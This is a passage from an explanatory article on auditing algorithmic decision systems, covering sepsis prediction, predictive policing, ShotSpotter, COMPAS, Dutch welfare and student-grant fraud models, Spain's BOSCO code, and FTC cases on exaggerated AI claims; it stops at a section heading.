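In 2022, Epic released a new sepsis model without the main flaws researchers had criticised in the old one, and hospitals could retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. The old model kept running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients.

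The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and matched or beat the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported at all but one site, where it fell just short. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
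| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Detection rate if those count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The last row is recalculated from the study's figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the study left out patients who became septic in that hour without a blood count. Excluding them is reasonable when evaluating the model, because it had no reliable score for them, but a hospital that wants to know how many of its septic patients will get a useful warning should still count them.

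The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get far more or far fewer alerts than it expected.

Precision also depends on what the auditor counts. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. The table counts patients, so an alert is correct if sepsis follows at any time during the stay. If the auditor counts each high score and checks for sepsis within the next four hours, precision falls to between 2% and 4%. Counting patients suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list, while counting scores is closer to what a nurse would experience if every high score set off an alarm, though hospitals can silence repeat alarms.

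Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of sepsis missed untreated cases, because it counted patients as septic only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can also count as correct partly because it prompted a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the definition requires. Responses to alerts can also make a system look less accurate, as with Robot Laura, whose alarms counted as false if nurses responded and the patient survived.

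The researchers found that the share of patients counted as septic did not change significantly when the four systems adopted the new model, which is some reassurance. But all four had already been using alerts from the old model, so the comparison can't show how diagnosis would differ without alerts. The study also wasn't designed to test whether the model saves lives.

Epic said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model by August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

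### Crime forecasts that the police ignored

Crime forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. If officers patrol a street because software flagged it and no burglary follows, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol prevented one. Patrols can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was, because officers may record crimes that nobody would otherwise have reported.

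Journalists at The Markup found a place where neither effect mattered much. Geolitica, known as PredPol until 2021, sold daily forecasts of where particular crimes would occur. The police in Plainfield, New Jersey, had bought the service but told the journalists that they rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares Geolitica's forecasts for most of 2018 with the city's crime reports. The journalists found the forecasts on an unsecured cloud server and obtained the crime reports and patrol records from the police through a public records request.

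Each forecast named a square about 500 feet across, a type of crime and a shift of just under 12 hours. The journalists enlarged the squares to 600 feet to be generous. They removed the 129 forecasts for which an officer had happened to be in the square at the forecast time, which left 23,631.

| | Forecasts | Forecasts that came true | Reported crimes | Crimes forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 32 (0.6%) | 139 | 20 (14%) |
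| Burglary | 10,141 | about 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All types covered | 23,631 | fewer than 100 | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The total number of correct forecasts comes from Wired's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). The Markup called the results only slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map.

Geolitica's forecasts of robberies and assaults in Plainfield seem to have been better than chance. The city covers about six square miles. A 600-foot square placed there at random would contain one of the 139 robberies or assaults during a random 12-hour period about once in 2,000 tries. Geolitica's forecasts came true about once in 180, or roughly 11 times as often. Its burglary forecasts were only about twice as good as random placement.

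Police officers don't choose locations at random, however, because they already know which streets have the most crime. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which 4.5% of the city's blocks accounted for half of all reported incidents. Those blocks had about 11 times the average amount of crime. If Plainfield's crime is similarly concentrated, a fixed list of its highest-crime blocks might have matched Geolitica's best result at no cost. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had stopped using the software, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers believed their own experience led them to similar predictions.

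The journalists could count only reported crimes, and a 2019 federal survey found that just 41% of victims of violent crime reported it to the police. If unreported robberies and assaults matched the forecasts as often as reported ones did, the success rate would still be only about 1.4%. A more serious problem is that the software was also trained on reported crime. If victims on a street don't call the police, the software underestimates crime there, and an auditor who checks its forecasts against the same reports will miss the error.

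Geolitica did not respond to the findings and planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the source code for Geolitica's prediction model.

### Gunshot alerts and missing evidence

SoundThinking's best-known product is ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire. The company's staff listen to each suspected gunshot, usually within a minute, and send an alert to the police if they think it is real. By mid-2023 New York City had paid $45.4 million for the service.

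Its contract with the police department (NYPD) required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, explains how the two sides calculated this figure:

performance = alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings the sensors missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

This formula counts every alert as a success, including alerts for fireworks, whereas a real detection rate would count only confirmed shootings. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, so it scored 78% (105 ÷ 135). If it had also sent 200 alerts for fireworks, its score would have risen to 91% (305 ÷ 335), enough to meet the target.

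The city's auditors instead checked what officers found when they arrived. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%) and judged 47 unfounded (5%). They could not confirm the other 771. Across the eight months the auditors sampled, the share of confirmed alerts ranged from 8% to 20%.

SoundThinking (2024) called the auditors' conclusions misleading and said ShotSpotter nearly always exceeded the contract's 90% standard. But false alarms inflate the results of the formula used for that standard. The company has a stronger objection to the auditors' count. Tom Chittum, a SoundThinking executive, told Smart Cities Dive that an unconfirmed alert may well be a real shooting, because gunmen flee, collect their casings or leave no witnesses. Police searching at night may also miss casings they would find the next day.

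The June figures are consistent with a precision for ShotSpotter anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if every one was real. A figure near the top of that range seems unlikely in a crowded city, because the NYPD accepted several kinds of evidence as confirmation, including a 911 call reporting a shooting. But nobody has shown how close the figure is to the bottom. The NYPD said that some alerts are confirmed later, but it did not keep track of them. The department could get a better estimate by sending officers back in daylight to a random sample of unconfirmed locations.

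Chittum's point also counts against the contract's formula, which treated an alert as a success without any evidence of gunfire but recorded a miss only when the police had confirmed a shooting. If someone fired a gun and picked up the casings, and there were no witnesses, the formula would not record a miss even if the system had failed to detect the shot.

Precision measures only part of the system's value. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 33 had no matching 911 call, so ShotSpotter alerted police to roughly one confirmed shooting a day that they might not otherwise have heard about. Officers also reached the scene 98 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots. The NYPD argued that the advantage was actually larger because people hesitate before calling. But officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm, or at least twice that if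 they went in pairs.

The auditors advised the NYPD not to renew the contract without a fuller evaluation. In February 2025 the New York City Comptroller sent the renewal back, but cited procedural flaws as the reason (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million.

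Cities still disagree about gunshot detection. CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology* reports on a November 2026 referendum, held as the city's mayor prepared to test a possible replacement for ShotSpotter. A month later, Phoenix renewed a $6 million contract for the technology, although *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that there is limited data showing that it works.

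### Checking a health score against the right outcome

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used predicted costs as a proxy for medical need. Comparing its scores only with later costs would have made it look accurate and fair, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same.

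They also compared the scores with the patients' illnesses and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*. The algorithm predicted spending, and health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it ranked Black patients too low.

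Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected for extra care. To simulate correcting the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5%. A model can't rank patients that precisely, so the researchers' comparison of two trained models is a better guide to what changing what a model predicts can achieve. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 27% when it predicted chronic illness.

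The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

### COMPAS: equal precision, unequal errors

In 2016 ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its journalists obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again over the next two years. The table groups medium and high scores as "higher risk", as ProPublica did.

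| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| Prevalence of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| Detection rate | 72% | 52% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false-positive rate, which was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied by emphasising precision, which was about the same for both groups.

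Both sides had their sums right. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why they could reach opposite conclusions, using an identity that holds for any table of this kind:

false-positive rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate

Among 1,000 people, the number of correct flags is 1,000 times the prevalence times the detection rate. If precision is 63%, there are 37 wrong flags for every 63 correct ones, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags times 37/63. Dividing that by the number of people who were not arrested again gives the false-positive rate.

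With the Broward County figures, the calculation is:

- Black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448
- White defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235

Most of the gap comes from the first and last terms. If Northpointe had improved COMPAS for white defendants until its precision and detection rate matched those for Black defendants, the false-positive rate for white defendants would have been 0.649 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. When prevalence differs between two groups, a score cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false-positive rate for both, unless it makes no false alarms or never flags anyone correctly.

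A developer can choose which of the measures to equalise. Setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants would equalise the false-positive rates, but a judge would then treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. Neither choice is a statistical error. Someone who worries most about jailing people who would not have reoffended has good reason to prefer ProPublica's measure, while a judge interpreting one defendant's score needs Northpointe's.

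ProPublica made a mistake in linking the records. When it could not follow people for a full two years, it kept those who had a new arrest but left out those who did not. Matias Barenstein, an economist, reported in 2019 that this had raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36% to 45%. The error made precision look better than it was. ProPublica's main finding still held, because the error hardly affected the false-positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest.

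Missing outcomes are harder to correct. A defendant held in jail can't be arrested for a new crime outside it, and judges are more likely to detain people they consider dangerous. Northpointe's score may have influenced some of those decisions. If it did, the data would be missing some of the outcomes needed to test the score.

A new arrest is also an imperfect measure of a new crime. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest Black residents more often for the same conduct. Part of the difference between 51% and 39% could then reflect policing instead of crime, and COMPAS could predict arrests with equal precision for both groups but crimes with unequal precision. ProPublica and Northpointe used the same arrest records, so neither analysis could measure the effect of policing.

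## Inspecting models, code and records from the inside

ProPublica never had the formula behind COMPAS. It could count the wrong scores, but it could not look up how much a defendant's age affected a score or whose records Northpointe had used to set the weights. An auditor with inside access can often find such details in the model, code or records.

Inspectors usually want to know what the developers trained a model to predict, which variables it uses and how it weights them, whose records are in the training data, and whether the code follows the rule it is supposed to implement. Getting access is often harder than doing the inspection. The table lists eight cases in which outsiders gained some form of access.

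| System | How outsiders won access | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Child-welfare risk model, Latin America | Contract with a ministry, prompted by the system's funder | Data, variables and performance |
| Welfare-fraud model, Rotterdam | Freedom-of-information requests | Model, code and, by accident, training data |
| Smart Check welfare model, Amsterdam | Freedom-of-information request | Model and code, plus tests that the city ran on personal data |
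| Student-grant risk profile, Netherlands | Contract with the agency that used it | Rule, case records and surviving documents |
| BOSCO energy-subsidy software, Spain | Supreme Court ruling | Source code |
| Face recognition, Buenos Aires | Court order | Records of searches |
| Nine Dutch government algorithms | Powers of the national audit office | Performance, bias, privacy and security |
| pymetrics hiring software, United States | Contract with the developer | Source code and documentation |

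In Buenos Aires, records revealed misuse of face recognition that testing the software's accuracy could not have uncovered. The law allowed the city to use the system only to look for people on a list of fugitives. Two civil-society groups, ODIA and CELS, brought a constitutional challenge, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that court-ordered examinations in 2022 showed officials had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The court declared the system unconstitutional.

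### A child-welfare score and its target

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. The client was the country's family policy ministry, but the audit happened because the international institution that had funded the system pressed for it. Eticas worked under a confidentiality agreement and still does not name the country. The institutions never released the report, so the public has only an anonymized summary, published by Galdon Clavell and Magaard in 2026, which outsiders cannot check.

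Every month the system gives childhood offices in pilot municipalities a list of children to look at first. It suggests an alert for children whose estimated risk is in the top 5%. The model uses 280 variables about the child, parents, siblings, household and surroundings, drawn from seven sources that include the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's own files.

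Users of the system understood the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model estimates whether a child will enter a protection programme that involves separation from the family. The developers chose this target from five candidates because the model could predict it best, although it was not the closest to what they wanted to know. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, because the programme has no room, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore identifies children who resemble the agency's past cases. Like the American health score that predicted costs, it can predict its target well and still miss people in need.

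The model's reported AUC was 0.94. Eticas called it inflated because separations are so rare (about 3 in every 1,000 children), but rarity does not raise an AUC. Eticas was right, though, that caseworkers need a different number. At the alert threshold, the model detected 73% of separations, so a caseworker who relied only on alerts would miss about one in four.

When 5% of children are flagged, precision is only about 4%, or one separation for every 23 alerts. A ministry might reasonably accept this if alerts lead social workers to offer families help, but it would be much harder to defend if alerts made officials more inclined to remove children.

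The auditors also found that the developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, when they trained and tested the model, but the system still scored these children every month. An outsider with black-box access would have received a normal-looking score for a 17-year-old and could not have told from it that the developers had never checked whether such scores were meaningful.

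Some variables had large weights although they rarely applied. Eticas wanted to remove them from the model and handle those cases with explicit rules. Its argument is strongest for maternal mental disability, which was recorded for almost nobody. But maternal substance abuse appeared in 0.3% of the training records. If those records covered most of the 3.9 million children, that would be thousands of cases, perhaps enough to estimate a weight.

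The developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model, but non-indigenous children still received high-risk predictions at only 0.78 times the rate of indigenous children. Other variables can carry much of the same information, since ethnic groups often differ in where they live and how much they earn. Removing indigenous status mainly made the disparity harder to monitor. Eticas recommended that the ministry record indigenous and migrant status to evaluate the model, but not use them in the score.

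Other patterns reflected which data the state held. The model had 40 variables about mothers and 15 about fathers, and having information about the mother on file roughly doubled the chance of a high-risk prediction. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be predicted high-risk. Children who were citizens received high-risk predictions at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, many of whom lack a national identification number and so barely appear in the records. Risk scores also rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell.

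Eticas concluded that the model worked in practice as a poverty detector. It had raised that concern publicly when the government announced the system, so it began the audit with an opinion. These ratios also compare how often the model predicted high risk for each group, not how often it was wrong, and poor children may really be separated from their families more often. The finding about the target is stronger because it depends on what the developers chose to predict, not on any measure of fairness.

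### Rotterdam's 315 variables

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The city had built the model with help from the consultancy Accenture. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of the people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

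Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years trying to obtain such a model by sending freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, *Suspicion Machines Methodology*). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam handed over its code and, after months of negotiation, the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. But the file containing the charts also held the underlying records, without names or phone numbers. The city later confirmed that it had included the records by mistake.

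The model combined 315 variables in 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person. The variables included age, gender, past relationships, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. One variable recorded the language each person spoke. Many people had the code "0" for this variable, and the city admitted that it did not know what the code meant.

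The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Random checks had found some irregularity in about 21% of cases, so a 50% improvement would mean about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance curve for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but even then about two-thirds of the people selected would have done nothing wrong.

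The training data help to explain the weakness. Age influenced the score far more than any other variable, and younger people scored higher. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of the same total size would have included about 880. The city had also combined randomly chosen people with people it had investigated because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups. If, for example, tips led to more confirmed cases than campaigns did, and more often concerned women, the model would learn to associate being a woman with fraud.

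Because the journalists had the model, they could run a much larger version of the paired test. They made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be placed in the high-risk group. People were 2.2 times as likely to be placed there if their Dutch was poor rather than good. Parenthood mattered less than it first appeared. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of almost 1.7, but when the journalists gave everybody one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the gap came from other things that parents have in common, such as a past relationship.

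Changing one variable at a time can produce profiles of people who hardly exist, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The journalists therefore repeated the tests on synthetic data, with mostly similar results. A bigger limitation is that they did not have the outcome of each investigation, so they could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not whether its scores were less accurate for women than for men.

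Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had shown similar bias. It had already paused the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. According to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city did so after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city's code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that nobody had used it.

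### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such mistakes with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the records in early 2023, the city complied at once. It could not legally share data on individual applicants, so it ran tests designed by the journalists and gave them the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this arrangement required trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, though the journalists saw no sign of tampering.

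Smart Check used 15 variables, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and a type of model that shows how much each variable adds to a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age. Its first version still treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
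| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but flags on them were more likely to be correct. As with COMPAS, which group can claim unfair treatment depends on the measure. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

To even out the burden, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation and more to those that had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this almost closed the gap between the two groups. In the city's internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than the city's caseworkers.

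Neither result held up when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in mid-2023. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. The city stopped the project in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

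The threshold was probably too low, which would be easy to fix. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversal in bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a fair model would produce a gap at least that large by chance about one time in six.

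Amsterdam also measured the bias of the people whom the model would replace, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to a process it had found to be biased.

*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists the system as out of use. But it still states that the model can judge which applications deserve investigation better than a member of staff can, even though the city last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had shown otherwise.

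### A student-grant rule with three criteria

For more than a decade, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a far simpler system. Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and some claimed it while living at home. DUO scored each student from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived close to their parents scored higher. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff then worked through the list and chose whom to check.

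In 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students defended by lawyers against DUO's accusations had a migration background. DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, to investigate. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing bias") confirms that the profile was a fixed rule with no self-learning or AI.

They also upheld one of DUO's claims. Its checks found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019, compared with less than 4% in random samples. This is strong evidence that the process as a whole was good at finding misuse, but weaker evidence about the scoring rule, because staff also used their own instructions to choose addresses.

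The investigators found some statistical support for using distance, but too little for education or age. Their random samples covered 680 students and included only about 25 cases of misuse, too few to compare several age groups and types of education. Algorithm Audit acknowledges that a larger sample might change the result. DUO had no good evidence for two of its three criteria, but the audit did not show that they were useless.

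The rule doesn't mention ethnicity, and DUO had no data on it, so Statistics Netherlands matched the students to their origins and supplied totals for groups. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) compares students of non-European background with those of Dutch origin in 2014. Students of non-European background were 2.0 times as likely to be rated high risk by the rule, 6.2 times as likely to be selected by staff for a home visit, and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse.

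Most of the disparity therefore arose after the algorithm had scored the students, so an inspector who read only the scoring rule would have missed it. Even among students whom the rule rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those of non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice in individual employees. It points to the instructions, which excluded student houses from visits and directed staff towards students registered with relatives or near their parents.

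Auditors often can't get statistics on ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that doesn't need them in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, using DUO's records. Their software sorts people into clusters and looks for clusters that a system treats differently. In one cluster of about 35,000 students, the rule had rated 50% as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. The researchers then used the national statistics to estimate that 41% of that cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% in the other two.

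The method can show an auditor where to look, but little more. The software grouped students by the same three criteria that determined their scores, so it was bound to find a high-scoring group. Only the national statistics showed that ethnicity was involved. Several of the researchers also work for Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool.

In 2024 the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. That November the Dutch data protection authority, which can investigate on its own initiative, found that DUO had violated European privacy law, according to DataGuidance.

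DUO had designed the profile 13 years before the audit and no longer had all the documents. Algorithm Audit could not rule out that some of the missing ones would have changed its conclusions. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) argue in *Can AI be Auditable?* that an organisation has to make a system auditable while building and running it, by documenting decisions, keeping logs and recording where data came from.

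### Whether the code follows the rule

Spain's BOSCO software decides whether a household meets the legal conditions for a discount on its electricity bill. Because it makes no predictions, it has no AUC, and an inspector only needs to check whether it applies the regulations correctly.

Civio, a Spanish non-profit newsroom, asked the government for BOSCO's source code in 2018. The national transparency council ordered the release of technical specifications and test results but not the code. Civio concluded from those documents that the program was refusing some people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners. Two lower courts then refused access to the code, citing security and intellectual property. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in Civio's favour. It held that intellectual property is not an absolute barrier when a public authority uses a program to decide what people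 are entitled to, and that the public has an interest in checking how such programs work.

Reading the code can reveal errors that black-box testing misses. Suppose the law grants a discount to every large family, whatever its income. If the program looks up income first and rejects anyone whose tax record is missing, it will refuse some families who qualify. A programmer could spot this in a few lines of code, but a tester with black-box access would find it only by thinking to submit a large family with no tax record. The inspector would still need case files to count the families affected, because the code doesn't show how many tax records are missing.

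The Supreme Court ruled on whether Civio could see the code, and left open whether BOSCO had decided cases correctly.

Inspection of pymetrics' code largely supported the company's claims. Applicants play computer games, and a model compares their results with those of an employer's successful staff. The company said it checked every model against the four-fifths rule before release and did not feed race or gender into the models. Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University examined the source code and reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the software passed their audit with minor caveats. They found that the code carried out the fairness tests correctly, that the models did not use demographic data directly, and that the company had reasonable safeguards against mistakes and manipulation.

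This is useful evidence, because an outsider could not have seen whether the company really ran the tests it advertised. But the scope was narrow, and the researchers did not examine whether people who do well at the games do well at the job, which is what employers pay for. The company ran its fairness tests on people who had already played the games, and a particular employer's applicants could differ from them. Later versions of the code could also differ from the one audited. The company funded the study and its employees co-authored it, which are reasons for caution about the scope more than about the findings. Finding out how real applicants fared would require hiring data, such as the pymetrics records used in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*.

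### Are deployed systems simpler than advertised?

Critics of AI marketing often suspect that systems sold as AI are very simple, and some inspections seem to support them. DUO's profile had three criteria, and BOSCO applies fixed conditions. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a Dutch "fraud scorecard" that was essentially a spreadsheet of risk factors and weights and scored hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients over about two decades.

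But other systems were very complicated. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees, and the child-welfare model had 280 variables. These cases come mostly from welfare agencies that journalists or funders had reason to examine, so they cannot show what share of deployed systems is simple.

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, has made the best attempt at a wider view, and it can examine agencies without their consent. Its first report on algorithms, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), surveyed how well government bodies knew and controlled their algorithms and set out a framework for auditing them, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*. The report still described self-learning algorithms as something that might come later.

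The court then applied its framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations. They ranged from simple to complex and included one that helps send traffic fines to the right address, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Only three met all the basic requirements. The others had problems such as poor control over performance, possible bias and the risk of data leaks, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The court chose the nine based on risk, so the failure rate among all government algorithms could be lower.

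The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counts 433 AI systems that 70 organisations were using or had used, of which 167 were experiments. Another 120 were in regular use, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). For more than half of the 433, the organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits. A count of AI systems would also leave out a rule like DUO's, which did more documented harm than most AI systems.

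These inspections support the conclusion that systems with serious consequences for people are sometimes very simple, but they do not establish that the systems were simpler than advertised. To show that, an inspector needs both the sales claim and the code, and public agencies seldom make sales claims. DUO, for example, never presented its profile as AI. A company gains by making its product sound advanced, but agencies may be tempted to do the opposite, since the Court of Audit found that government organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

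Simplicity need not be a fault in a model. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted new arrests in Broward County about as accurately as COMPAS, at roughly 65% to 67%. In a larger test published in 2020, Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams almost 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best entries were only slightly better than a basic model with four variables. Some tasks, such as transcribing speech, do need complex models. But when predicting what will happen to people from administrative records, extra complexity has often improved accuracy very little, as in Rotterdam.

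Simplicity is a fault when the buyer has paid for something more, or when nobody has checked the few factors a model uses. A simple system should at least be easier to check. DUO's rule distinguished four types of education, five age groups and eight known distances, so anyone could have written it out as a table of 160 rows, which would be impossible with Rotterdam's 315 variables.

The criteria had also been public since 2012, in letters to parliament and in court judgments. Algorithm Audit found no evidence that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, lawyers, journalists or campaigners had warned DUO that the criteria might lead to bias. In 2019, after the scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked whether its profile discriminated directly, and correctly concluded that it did not. It does not seem to have considered indirect discrimination. The problem became public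 in 2023, when journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending.

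## Fraud and consumer-protection cases about AI claims

Some government agencies can force companies that sell AI to hand over the records behind their claims about it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive advertising. It can send a company a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, for documents, written answers and testimony. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has similar powers when a company may have misled investors, and federal prosecutors can use grand juries and search warrants.

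Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing". Investigators ask what evidence a company had when it made a claim, then compare its marketing with its test results, payroll, emails and internal statistics.

### The substantiation standard

An American advertiser must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before publishing it. The FTC can win a case by showing that the company lacked good evidence when it published the claim, without proving the claim false. Evidence the company gathers later usually isn't a defense.

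Under a policy statement from the 1980s, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is wrong, the benefit if it is right, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement refers to proof, as in "tests show", the company must have at least the proof it cites, and a figure such as "98.3% accuracy" implies that someone measured it.

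The substantiation standard presumes non-compliance, in Cen and Alur's terms, because a vendor with no test results fails it. The FTC therefore doesn't have to build its own test, but it can also win a case without the public learning how well the product works.

DoNotPay sold a subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without the FTC having to evaluate any of the chatbot's legal documents.

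### Workado and the 53% figure

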